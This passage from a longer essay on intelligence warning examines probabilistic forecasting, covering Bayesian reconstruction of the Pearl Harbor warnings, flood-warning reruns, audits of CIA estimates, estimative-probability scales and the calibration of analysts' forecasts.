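Stark's warning three days earlier had been broader. *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack* reprints his message of November 24, which warned of a possible "surprise aggressive movement in any direction", including against the Philippines or Guam. On December 1 the Office of Naval Intelligence drafted a report that did include Hawaii among the possible targets. According to *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating* (Ford, 1991), the report never went out, because the War Plans Division demanded changes that its drafters would not accept.

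In Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet and General Walter Short commanded the Army's forces. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) found that they discussed the war warning and concluded that Japan would attack in the western Pacific. Kimmel sent aircraft to the islands of Midway and Wake but otherwise kept the fleet much as it was. Turner had expected the carriers to put to sea, ready for war. The Army had sent Short a separate message, reprinted in OLLI's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, that called Japan's next move "unpredictable". He prepared for sabotage and lined up his aircraft in rows, which made them easier to bomb.

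Adding Hawaii to the list might not have changed this. Both commanders had copies of a letter from early 1941, quoted in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, whose author thought it "easily possible" that a war would begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or base at Pearl Harbor and ranked air bombing as the greatest danger. Yet in 1944 Kimmel told an Army board that no intelligence had given him reason to expect an air attack. In *Critical Period*, the board replied that his own earlier plans had treated one as the principal concern. The commanders knew of the scenario, but nobody had given them a current estimate of its probability.

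An even more specific report had come from Tokyo. Ambassador Joseph Grew sent it in a telegram on January 27, 1941, which the US government published in 1943 as *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*. Grew passed on a rumor from Peru's minister, Ricardo Rivera Schreiber, who had heard from many sources, one of them Japanese, that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor in case of "trouble" with the United States. The minister reported the plan although it "seemed fantastic". According to a blog post, Pillar to Post's *Is January 27, 1941 the Real Day of Infamy?* (2014), the tip reached Stark and Kimmel, and both discounted it.

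They had some reason for doubt. *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008) recounts that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto adopted the idea of striking Pearl Harbor only that January, and that Japan's naval staff opposed it for months before agreeing by September. But a rumor that is probably false can still raise the small probability of an attack, and it is worth reconsidering when other evidence arrives. Ford lists Grew's report among the many clues that different American offices held in 1941 and never put together.

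### What the radio silence meant

The US Navy could not read Japan's naval codes, so it tracked Japanese ships mainly by studying the pattern of their radio messages and the directions they came from. On November 26 its station in the Philippines reported that the carriers were still near the bases of Sasebo and Kure, in southwestern Japan. By Blum and Paté-Cornell's account, the Americans heard nothing more from the carriers until the attack. On December 1 naval intelligence concluded that they were still in home waters.

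Turner told the investigators that a sudden drop in Japanese radio traffic in late November had convinced his office that the fleet had put to sea rather than stayed in port. Ships can be silent in either case. Kimmel would have seen the disagreement about the fleet's location if the warning had given a probability for each possibility.

Hanyok argues that the Americans were also listening to fake messages. Before the carriers left a remote bay in the Kuril Islands, north of Japan's main islands, on November 26, some of their regular radio operators had gone ashore in Japan to send dummy messages under the ships' old call signs. The Japanese used the regular operators because American listeners could recognize an operator by the way he tapped the key. On November 22 the station in the Philippines took a bearing that placed the carrier Akagi at Sasebo, when it was in the Kurils. Two naval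 intelligence officers who had served in Hawaii insisted after the war that such tricks could not have fooled them. *A New View of Pearl Harbor* instead attributes American ignorance of the fleet's position to a shortage of codebreakers.

The dispute matters because the model treats silence as the only evidence after November 26. If analysts also heard a carrier's call sign from Sasebo and believed it was genuine, careful updating would have made them more confident that the carriers were at home.

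### The model step by step

The analyst begins with a prior, the probability she gives each scenario before new evidence arrives. In July 1941 the Army had listed five places that Japan might try to seize: Manila Bay, Singapore and the Kra Peninsula, Borneo, Thailand, and the Kurils. Hawaii was not among them. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu as a sixth possible target because Japan's carriers might first strike American forces that could interfere, rather than the land Japan wanted. They gave Oahu a prior of 6.2% and Manila Bay 55.3%. After they accounted for the failed talks and a report of two new Japanese task forces, the probability for Manila Bay rose to 85.5% and for Oahu to 9.5%.

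The most likely hypothesis therefore depended on the question. Borneo was the most likely place for Japan to seize, at 38.9%, but had only a 2% chance of being the carriers' target. If Turner's account of the war warning is right, he answered the question of where Japan would land, but Kimmel also needed to know where the carriers might attack.

Blum and Paté-Cornell then modeled the fleet's movement by dividing the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance a fleet covers in a day at 27 knots. In each 12-hour period, the fleet either stays in its triangle or moves to a neighboring one, most likely one closer to its target. A fleet with orders to hurry has a 5% chance of staying put in each period, and one with time to spare has a 40% chance. The fleet attacks once it is within about 300 nautical miles of the target.

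After each period of silence, the analyst updates her probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(position given silence) = P(position) × P(silence given position) ÷ P(silence)

She multiplies the probability of each position by the chance that a fleet there would be silent, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. Drawing on wartime documents, Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of silence at 0.8 in home waters or the open ocean and 0.5 near Oahu. They put it at 0.2 near the Mandates, Japanese-held islands in the Pacific where American analysts were used to hearing a lot of radio traffic. The starting probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple:

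| Position of the fleet | Probability before | Chance of silence there | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home waters | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 48% |
| Open ocean | 15% | 0.8 | 0.12 | 24% |
| Near Oahu | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Near the Mandates | 45% | 0.2 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.50 | 100% |

The silence makes the Mandates much less likely. Oahu stays at 10%, because the chance of silence under that scenario is 0.5, the same as the overall chance of silence in this example. Home waters start out twice as likely as the open ocean and remain so, since the fleet would be equally quiet in port or crossing the Pacific.

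Geography helps to distinguish the scenarios over time. A fleet moving fast to Manila Bay would soon enter waters near the Philippines or China, where Blum and Paté-Cornell think silence is less likely, whereas most of the way to Oahu is open ocean. As the silence continues, the probabilities of a fast move on Oahu and a slow move on Manila Bay therefore rise in the model. The model also includes a 90% chance that the listening station in the Philippines is working and a 70% chance that the one in Hawaii is, because silence carries no information if both have failed.

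Even so, the probability of an attack on Oahu stayed low. On December 5 it was about 0.5% for the next four days, and on December 6 it was 2.5% for the next seven. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that an analyst using their model would not have put a high probability on an attack on Pearl Harbor by December 7, because the prior was so low.

### Why the model raises an alert

In the last step, the analyst compares the expected cost of alerting now with that of alerting later. Waiting gives her more evidence and postpones the cost of an alert, but the planned response for Oahu needs two days' lead time. Blum and Paté-Cornell also discount future costs by 1.5% a day, because American commanders thought they would be better prepared for a later war.

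The paper assigns a loss of 1 to a surprise strike on Oahu, 0.1 to a surprise strike on Manila Bay, and 0.00001 to an alert for either. Manila Bay was nine times as likely to be the target, but the expected loss was slightly higher at Oahu (0.095 × 1 = 0.095) than at Manila Bay (0.855 × 0.1 ≈ 0.086). With these losses, the model issues an Oahu alert on December 2, when the probability of an imminent attack there was too small to see on the paper's chart.

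By the cost-loss rule, an alert at that cost is worth issuing whenever the chance of preventing the loss is above one in 100,000. Half a percent is 500 times that threshold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumed cost, which Blum and Paté-Cornell chose themselves. They searched the papers of the White House, Army, Navy and State Department but could not find how officials weighed an attack against the cost of putting the fleet on alert. They justify their figures only by their "sense of history".

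A dearer alert can reverse the advice. Treat December 5 as a single choice, with a half-percent chance of attack and an alert that would prevent the whole loss:

| Cost of an alert (surprise strike on Oahu = 1) | Alert pays if the chance of attack is above | Advice at half a percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 | Alert |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | Alert |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | Don't alert |
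| 0.05 | 1 in 20 | Don't alert |

The advice changes when an alert costs 0.005, or one two-hundredth of the loss. Fuel and a few days of missed training would probably cost far less than that fraction of a fleet. But commanders would have had to accept about 199 false alarms for every real attack, and false alarms had already done damage in 1941. Ford reports that an Army intelligence officer, Colonel Rufus Bratton, predicted that war would begin on November 30 and lost credibility when it didn't. Short testified that the many alerts he received that year had made war seem less imminent. Washington also feared that a conspicuous military move might provoke Japan.

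The model leaves out much of this cost. It assumes that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. Blum and Paté-Cornell found that, near their chosen values, the result was less sensitive to the cost of an alert than to the cost of a missed attack, but that finding doesn't extend to an alert that costs hundreds of times as much.

The silence may also have affected the alert less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. The model's projection from November 27 already favored an Oahu alert in early December, and later updates did not change that date. The assumed costs and the fleet's sailing time seem to have largely determined the timing, although Blum and Paté-Cornell note that the alert would have come later if they had thought silence less likely in the open ocean.

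### Hindsight and wrong priors

Blum and Paté-Cornell call their analysis entirely illustrative, since they knew how the crisis ended. Hindsight is hardest to rule out in their decision to include Oahu. They defend it by citing 1941 reports that Japan might act "unpredictably", a word they think one author used as a euphemism for attacking the Pacific Fleet. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so if an analyst working from the Army's list had left Oahu out, no amount of silence could have led to an Oahu alert.

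The model divides all of the probability among six targets and leaves none for anything else, so it can warn only of a crisis that somebody has already imagined. It also assumes, as naval intelligence did in 1941, that Japan would attack one target at a time. Japanese forces actually struck several places within hours of each other.

The model also provides no way to detect that its priors are wrong. The chance of an attack on Manila Bay by December 11 is 71% with the chosen priors, but 16% if all six targets start out equally likely. For the starting position, Blum and Paté-Cornell followed naval intelligence and placed the carriers at Sasebo with a probability of 100%, when the ships were leaving the Kurils. They did this although they advise analysts never to treat a signal as certain.

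The example also required about 14,000 probability judgments. Simple rules generated most of them, and many would not change from one period to the next, but somebody still had to choose the rules. Blum and Paté-Cornell suggest that agencies could assess whole classes of signals in advance. They concede that this would make it easier to overlook a crisis that doesn't fit the classes.

### Two other forecasts from 1941

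Ford gave similar advice without using a model. He wrote an imaginary intelligence estimate dated December 4, 1941, using only facts that at least one American officer knew at the time. Japan had ordered several embassies and consulates to destroy their codes, its navy had changed its call signs twice in about a month, and the Americans had lost track of its carriers. In his estimate, most agencies think an early attack on American targets is unlikely, while a minority sees at least an even chance of attacks on the Philippines and Hawaii. All agree to send both places an urgent warning and to require the commanders there to report what they have done.

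Ford concludes that estimators should point out an unlikely outcome when its consequences would be momentous, and that policymakers should plan for a range of outcomes. But he invented the minority's estimate of an even chance, just as Blum and Paté-Cornell chose their costs. His figure covers a vaguer period and more targets than their half a percent, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between them suggests that the surviving evidence only loosely constrains the probability.

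One real forecast from the time did use numbers. On November 27 Stanley Hornbeck, a senior East Asia expert at the State Department, offered odds of five to one that the United States and Japan would not be at war by December 15, three to one for January 15, and even money for March 1. He concluded that the country was not on "the immediate verge" of war. This reassuring summary drew attention away from his own odds, which implied a one in six chance of war in less than three weeks, enough to justify expensive precautions. Ford counts the memo among the obstacles that a more alarming estimate would have faced.

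### Running past flood forecasts again

Pearl Harbor is a single case, and it is famous because the unlikely attack happened. To learn whether it is good policy to issue an alert when the probability of attack is half a percent, researchers would also have to reconstruct the many tense weeks in which nothing followed, and count the losses those alerts would have caused. Blum and Paté-Cornell can show that an Oahu alert was a reasonable choice given certain beliefs and potential losses, but not how often such alerts would be worthwhile or whether Kimmel would have sent his ships to sea.

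Flood forecasters can come closer to a fair test, because they have records of quiet days as well as floods. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, reran nearly 11 years of forecasts for the White Cart Water, a small river that floods parts of Glasgow. They first used the forecasting model's single predicted water level and warned whenever it was above flood level. They then used the model's past errors to turn each prediction into a probability of flooding, and tried different thresholds for warning. Of 15,872 forecasts made three hours ahead, 15 preceded water above flood level:

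| Rule for warning | Floods warned of | Floods missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted level is above flood level | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Probability of flooding is at least 70% | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Probability of flooding is at least 50% | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Probability of flooding is at least 20% | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| Probability of flooding is at least 10% | 15 | 0 | 17 |

If each preventable loss counts as 1, a household without warnings would lose 15 over the whole period. If precautions cost a tenth of the loss they prevent, the single prediction would reduce the household's total for precautions and losses to 9.8, and warnings at 10% would reduce it to 3.2. If precautions cost half of the loss, warnings at 10% would be worse than none, with a total of 16, but warnings at 50% would reduce the total to 12.

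The single prediction did exactly as well as a 70% threshold, so much of the gain came from warning at lower probabilities. Verkade and Werner point out that a service might get the same benefit from a single prediction by warning at a lower predicted water level, though this would still impose one threshold on everybody.

The rerun makes both kinds of forecast look better than they would have been in practice, because Verkade and Werner gave the model the rain that actually fell, which a forecaster could not have known. They assumed that users would choose the best threshold for their costs, and they did not check whether the probabilities were well calibrated. There were only 15 cases of flooding, so a few different outcomes could noticeably change the comparison. Even perfect warnings three hours ahead would have reduced the expected flood damage of about £395,000 a year by only 3%, before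 counting the cost of precautions, because people can't move much in three hours.

*How do I know if I've improved my continental scale flood early warning system?* later applied the approach to a much larger system, the European Flood Awareness System, which combines several sets of weather forecasts to warn of floods across the continent. The paper recommends using the full combination, but it found no correlation between the skill of the forecasts and the value of the warnings. A flood service that improves its forecasts therefore has to check separately whether its warnings have become more useful.

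## What intelligence estimates have reported

Researchers could rerun the Glasgow flood forecasts because forecasters had kept the data. Intelligence agencies record their forecasts as prose and keep most of them secret. But the CIA has released enough old National Intelligence Estimates for outsiders to count how often the estimates described more than one outcome and how often they gave a probability.

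### An audit of 379 estimates

Friedman and Zeckhauser worked from the estimates that the CIA had published through its Historical Review Program. The collection had 426 entries. They dropped 47, including duplicates, update memoranda and papers that were still heavily classified, which left 379 estimates written between 1964 and 1994. They then counted how many possible outcomes each estimate considered and how it expressed their likelihood:

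| Content of the estimate | Estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A single possibility, with no explanation of alternatives | 200 | 53% |
| Three or more possibilities | 112 | 30% |
| A range of outcomes with no sense of how likely each was | 70 | 18% |
| Any number for a probability | 16 | 4% |

The categories overlap, so the rows don't add up to 379. By subtraction, another 67 estimates seem to have weighed exactly two possibilities.

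Friedman and Zeckhauser counted numbers broadly, including betting odds and phrases such as "close to even". One of the 16 estimates, from 1994, gave a 70% chance that South Africa's election would take place on schedule. Another, from 1982, gave a 10 to 20% chance that the Soviet Union would abandon the treaty limiting missile defenses.

The estimates were vague about the probability of war. A 1978 estimate called a deliberate Warsaw Pact attack on NATO "highly unlikely", and a 1983 estimate called the Soviets "unlikely" to start a limited nuclear conflict. Readers already knew that the danger was small, so these phrases added little. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a 1% chance of attack each year would justify very different policies from a 0.01% chance. Over 30 years, the chance of war would be about 26% at the higher rate and about 0.3% at the lower one.

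The audit is a limited guide to intelligence reporting in general. The CIA chose which estimates to release, and the collection ends before the reforms that followed the Iraq war. Estimates are also a small part of what agencies write. Friedman and Zeckhauser assume that flaws in these heavily scrutinized papers would also appear in less scrutinized ones, but at least one agency routinely used percentages for a while in the 1970s. Officials also learn things that never appear in formal papers, and the former analyst in The Cipher Brief thinks the best intelligence work is often an email or a phone call.

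A count of documents also cannot show whether fuller estimates would have changed any decision. That would require comparing what officials did with and without the missing scenarios, but a government faces each crisis only once.

Some scenarios are screened out before anyone drafts an estimate. Under the US Army's manual for collecting information from human sources, officers grade each report with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the content. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that both grades measure how likely the report is to be true, not how much it would matter if it were. The content grade also falls if a report contradicts other information.

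They imagine two reports from equally unreliable sources, one that Iran is about three years from a nuclear bomb and another that Saudi Arabia is equally close. An officer would be more tempted to discard the report about Saudi Arabia, although it could change policymakers' views far more. They suggest using the letter alone to judge the information's reliability and the number to record how new or original it is.

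### Four scenarios for the Soviet Union

Only one of the 379 estimates, *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR* (November 1990), gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes in a single table. It set out four scenarios for the following year, each with a "rough probability" and two or three short points of explanation. The most likely scenario came first but got no more space than the others.

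The most likely scenario in the table was continued deterioration short of anarchy, with a chance close to even. The other three were anarchy, military intervention and a hopeful turn labeled "light at the end of the tunnel", each with a chance of one in five or less. A reader who received only the most likely hypothesis would have expected the decline to continue. A reader of the table could see that the other three scenarios combined were about as likely, and that one of them involved the army. In August 1991 hard-liners sent tanks into Moscow in a coup that failed within days. One event can't show that the probabilities were right, but officials who had read the table had reason to plan for something like the coup.

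"One in five or less" is still vague, since it covers both 20% and 1%. But if the four scenarios covered every possibility, their probabilities added up to 100%, so if the first had a 50% chance, the other three averaged about 17%. A reader could work out that those three couldn't all be remote, but not which of them was the most likely.

Other estimates came close to this format. A 1991 paper listed several possible Soviet futures in a table but gave no numerical probabilities. A 1992 paper on Russia gave numerical probabilities for several outcomes, though not in a table.

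Friedman and Zeckhauser think such tables would also make estimates easier to write. Analysts often argue over whether a threat is "significant", the word a 1964 estimate used for the danger that Cuba would fire on an American U-2 spy plane. They also merge or blur opposing views to reach an agreed text. They would have less reason to do either if every scenario had its own line and probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that analysts would still disagree about the probabilities.

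Friedman and Zeckhauser are less convincing when they suggest that reporting a probability for each hypothesis would largely remove confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already thinks. They reason that an analyst who has not chosen a single hypothesis has nothing to defend. But an analyst who has published a 90% probability can defend that figure as stubbornly as a flat prediction.

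### How layout ranks scenarios

Even an estimate that mentions an alternative can make it look unimportant. The opening section of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq began with 42 paragraphs supporting the judgment that Iraq had continued its weapons programs and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The main doubt, that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons, appeared in a two-paragraph box at the end of the section.

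The comparison is a little unfair, because the 42 paragraphs also covered chemical and biological weapons, while the box was only about the nuclear program. Anyone who read the whole section would also have seen the box. But without probabilities, readers could judge the weight of the two views only by the space and position each received. They could not tell whether the box reflected a 10% chance that the nuclear judgment was wrong or a 50% chance.

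Stating a probability might not have prevented the error. Analysts who believed the main judgment might have given it 90%, and officials who wanted a war could have quoted that figure. But the analysts would at least have had to decide how much doubt they had.

Later estimates defined their terms more carefully but did not always follow the definitions. The 2007 estimate on Iran distinguished likelihood from confidence. Its key judgments then used "confidence" 19 times to express how likely a statement was to be true, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same prediction. Friedman and Zeckhauser trace this habit to the belief that each question has one right answer. An analyst who believes this tends to treat a low probability as a sign of poor evidence.

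### Competing hypotheses

Many analysts learn Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method meant to stop them from settling on their first idea. Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, described it in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst lists the possible explanations or outcomes and the evidence, then marks in a table whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. She then looks for evidence that contradicts the hypotheses rather than evidence that supports them, because the same fact can support several.

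Suppose that a country's tanks have arrived at its neighbor's border, a month after the two began talks over territory:

| Evidence | Routine drill | Bluff to influence the talks | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks arrive at the border | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| The army scheduled the move a year ago | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |
| Reservists stay at home | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
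| Ammunition stays in distant depots | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |

The tanks fit all three hypotheses, so they don't help the analyst choose between them. One other item of evidence counts against a bluff and two count against an invasion, so she would rank the drill as the strongest hypothesis and the invasion as the weakest.

Friedman and Zeckhauser object to that ranking. Heuer introduced the method as a way to find the correct explanation or the most likely outcome, and official manuals tell analysts to concentrate on disproving hypotheses. If the ranking corresponds to probabilities of 75, 20 and 5%, with a bluff second and an invasion last, and an invasion would do a hundred times as much harm as a bluff, then the expected harm from an invasion is 25 times as great. An analyst who works down the list would give the least attention to the scenario that should most influence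 precautions. They also worry about the advice to consider combining hypotheses, since a merged category can hide a dangerous outcome inside a milder one.

Heuer's instructions answer part of this objection. He tells analysts to report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, because decision makers may need a fallback plan if a less likely one proves true. He also warns them not to reject a hypothesis just because they have no evidence for it yet. An analyst who followed these instructions would produce something close to a probability distribution, at least in words. But the method doesn't account for how much harm each outcome would do, so the harm from an invasion wouldn't move it up her list.

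The criticism applies more fully to a 2011 handbook that Heuer wrote with Randolph Pherson, a former intelligence officer. In one of its techniques, analysts sort hypotheses by credibility and choose those "most deserving of attention" from the top of the list. They could discard an unlikely but ruinous scenario before anyone has studied it.

Disproving hypotheses also works better for some questions than for others. The tubes that US intelligence found on their way to Iraq either were centrifuge parts or were not, so good enough evidence could have ruled out one answer. But no evidence can yet rule out an outcome that depends on a choice a foreign leader hasn't made.

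### "A serious possibility"

Analysts who do mention a probability usually express it in words. In a March 1951 estimate, US analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower.

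Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what they had meant by the wording they had agreed on. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance of attack (odds of 1 to 4) to an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1). A policymaker considering a precaution that was worth taking only if the chance was above 50% would have received opposite advice from different members.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of phrases used to express probability. They began by giving odds to 11 phrases, but decided that such fine distinctions went beyond the evidence. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5 points). Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to forbid adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

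Kent's scheme was weakest for unlikely events. He accepted both "virtually impossible" and "some slight chance" as synonyms for "almost certainly not", although most readers would probably prepare for a slight chance and ignore a virtual impossibility. His rule for "possible" also left some of the most worrying events without odds. He hoped the word would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but admitted that this would not work if analysts used it too often.

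Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted the idea because they thought a writer on uncertain matters could convey only a general impression, and that many readers would miss a precise meaning anyway. Kent conceded the point about readers, though he deplored it, and gave up hope of printing his table in every estimate. His colleagues changed their habits little over the next three decades. In the audit, which begins in the year he published his essay, only 16 estimates gave numbers.

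The Defense Intelligence Agency went further for a time. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts that senior Pentagon officials had complained about phrases such as "it is believed", and that General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in 1976, wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. In January 1976 the agency began marking judgments in some of its reports with a percentage for the chance that the judgment was right and a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources.

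The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Of the 128 who replied, most favored the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began giving percentages for all major judgments in one series of reports. The practice lasted at least until August 1977, and probably about two years longer.

The trial shows that analysts could put numbers in routine reports and that some readers welcomed them. It is weak evidence that the numbers were useful, because only 17% of those asked replied, and readers who liked the change may have been more willing to answer. Those who replied mostly said the figures gave them more confidence in the reports, which could be bad if the figures were wrong. The percentages also described how sure analysts were of a single judgment, so a reader who saw "70%" learned that there was a 30% chance of something else, but not what it might be.

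### The official scales

Governments have since adopted scales much like Kent's. ODNI has seven bands. The British yardstick, which the government's head of intelligence assessment oversees, also has seven, with gaps between them. NATO's intelligence doctrine has five:

| United States | Britain | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Highly unlikely: under 10% |
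| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Highly likely: over 90% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | |

The scales would have helped Kent's board, because a member who meant 20% could not have approved the same phrase as one who meant 80%. But the scales differ, so "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20% in a British paper and less than 10% in a NATO one. Britain has also kept "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban.

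All three scales are least informative about very small probabilities. The lowest British and NATO bands include both a 1 in 20 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance, although the first is 500 times the second. The US scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 1 in 10,000, and an analyst would probably use "remote". For the river town, a 1 in 20 chance that the wall fails would justify spending up to $4.5 million more on moving people than on sandbags, but a 1 in 10,000 chance would justify only up to $9,000 more.

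Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that, as a compromise between precision and modesty, analysts could round most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points but state small ones more precisely, as 1% or 2%. Chances far below 1% would need to be expressed as odds, such as 1 in 1,000.

ODNI's standards address unlikely scenarios more fully in their rules on alternatives than in their likelihood scale. In those rules, ODNI tells analysts to identify and assess plausible alternatives, particularly when unlikely events could have "high-impact results", and to name the signs that would raise or lower the likelihood of each. But the rules list likelihood as only one of several things analysts might discuss, along with assumptions and implications for the United States. An analyst can therefore describe a dangerous alternative without giving its probability and still meet the standard.

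### Arguments over reform

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive that contains these standards in April 2026. Its critics disagree about what is wrong with it. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief wants four bands instead of seven, with "unlikely" for less than 30% and "possible" for 30 to 50%. Fewer bands might well prevent the pointless debates over "likely" and "very likely" that the analyst remembers sitting through. But "unlikely" would then cover both the 21% and the 3% scenarios in the Puerto Rico forecast.

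A different opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, from May 2026, argues that the standards suit long written reports but give little guidance on maps, images and dashboards. Sharp visuals can make a judgment look more certain than the evidence allows, so the piece proposes showing uncertainty on them with overlays and pop-up notes. It also suggests that AI tools could test competing hypotheses on a scale that once required too much work.

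Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, say the standards have brought a modest improvement, because shared terms make it easier to compare agencies' conclusions. But they find that the underlying ideas differ little from those in a 1949 book by Kent.

Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, wants Congress to write the standards into law. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) points out that the standards bind analysts but not the officials who can withdraw their work. She cites the CIA's retraction of 19 finished reports, which its director said did not meet standards of objectivity. Under her proposal, an agency that withdrew or substantially revised a report would have to give written reasons, inform the congressional intelligence committees and preserve any dissent.

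Curlee also describes a three-page CIA note that the White House released in July 2026. According to the note, China's Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat President Trump. The note did not describe its sources or indicate how likely the claim was to be true. It also did not mention that the intelligence agencies had jointly reached a different conclusion, that China did not try to affect the 2020 election. Curlee is a strong critic of the administration, which says it is restoring objectivity.

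The National Intelligence Council, which is responsible for national estimates, has also lost staff. Curlee and Feinberg report that Bill Pulte dismissed at least 21 of its career employees while he was acting director of national intelligence. Palmer (2026) reports in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, has begun to reverse changes made by his two predecessors. But the CIA has been reluctant to lend the council analysts, Intelligence Online reported in November (*Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine*, 2026). A short-staffed council may find it harder to examine several scenarios thoroughly.

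### Possibilities and probabilities

Some warning specialists think better wording can't solve the problem, because warning requires a different way of working. Cynthia Grabo, a longtime US warning analyst, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* that warning takes exhaustive research by people willing to pursue signs of an attack that most of their colleagues doubt. In her view, it doesn't come from a majority vote among analysts or from routine reporting on current events.

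In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) contrasts this "warning mindset" with the traditional habit of making a "most likely" assessment and then maintaining it as the agency's line. He drew his principles from the literature and from consultations with practitioners, so they reflect specialists' beliefs rather than test results. He wants agencies to explore threats that nobody is yet tracking, monitor known ones, follow fast-moving crises, and ensure that explicit warnings reach someone with the authority to act.

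Maintaining a line makes it hard to report a small change in the probability of an unlikely scenario. If the chance of an attack rises from 1% to 5%, the most likely hypothesis is still that there will be no attack, so an analyst whose job is to update the line has nothing new to write. But the same rise was enough to change the best precaution in the river town.

Proctor also advises analysts to focus on "possibilities over probabilities". This helps when they are listing scenarios, because it keeps them from dropping unlikely ones too early. But it is poor advice for the warning itself, because it can lead to probability neglect, particularly if the analyst is also trying to persuade, as Proctor wants. Grabo, by contrast, described warning as an assessment of probabilities.

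## Accuracy records: can the probabilities of rare scenarios be trusted?

If analysts give an attack a 5% chance, the figure helps a decision maker only if attacks follow about one in twenty such statements. A single forecast can't show whether they do, because a 5% event may or may not happen however good the forecast was. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts, group them by stated probability and count how often the events happened. An invented record of 1,000 forecasts shows how this works:

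| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 50% | 200 | 96 | 48% |
| 90% | 100 | 81 | 81% |

This forecaster is well calibrated at 10%, nearly so at 50% and overconfident at 90%. Events that she gave a 1% chance happened three times as often as she said, and this is the error that matters to the manager of the river town. It has little effect on the usual summary measure, the calibration index, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, weighting each row by its number of forecasts. The 90% row accounts for 77% of the index and the 1% row for only 15%, although the 1% row has four times as many forecasts.

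Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. She also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

### Forecasts of foreign affairs

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence agencies don't track their accuracy and so don't know what biases their analysts have. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, found that US agencies checked whether analysts followed good procedures and investigated famous failures, but had never systematically scored their estimates. When Congress held hearings on the Arab uprisings of 2011, the agencies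 had no record of how well they had anticipated other events in the region.

From 2005 to 2011, analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts against outcomes determined by outside experts. In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50%. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The two studies used different questions, so the gap may be partly because the Canadian analysts' questions were easier.

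The analysts were too cautious: events they called likely happened even more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. This underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected it with a formula that pushes every probability toward 0 or 100%, then moved each result to the nearest step on the analysts' scale:

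| Analysts' probability | After the formula | Nearest step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
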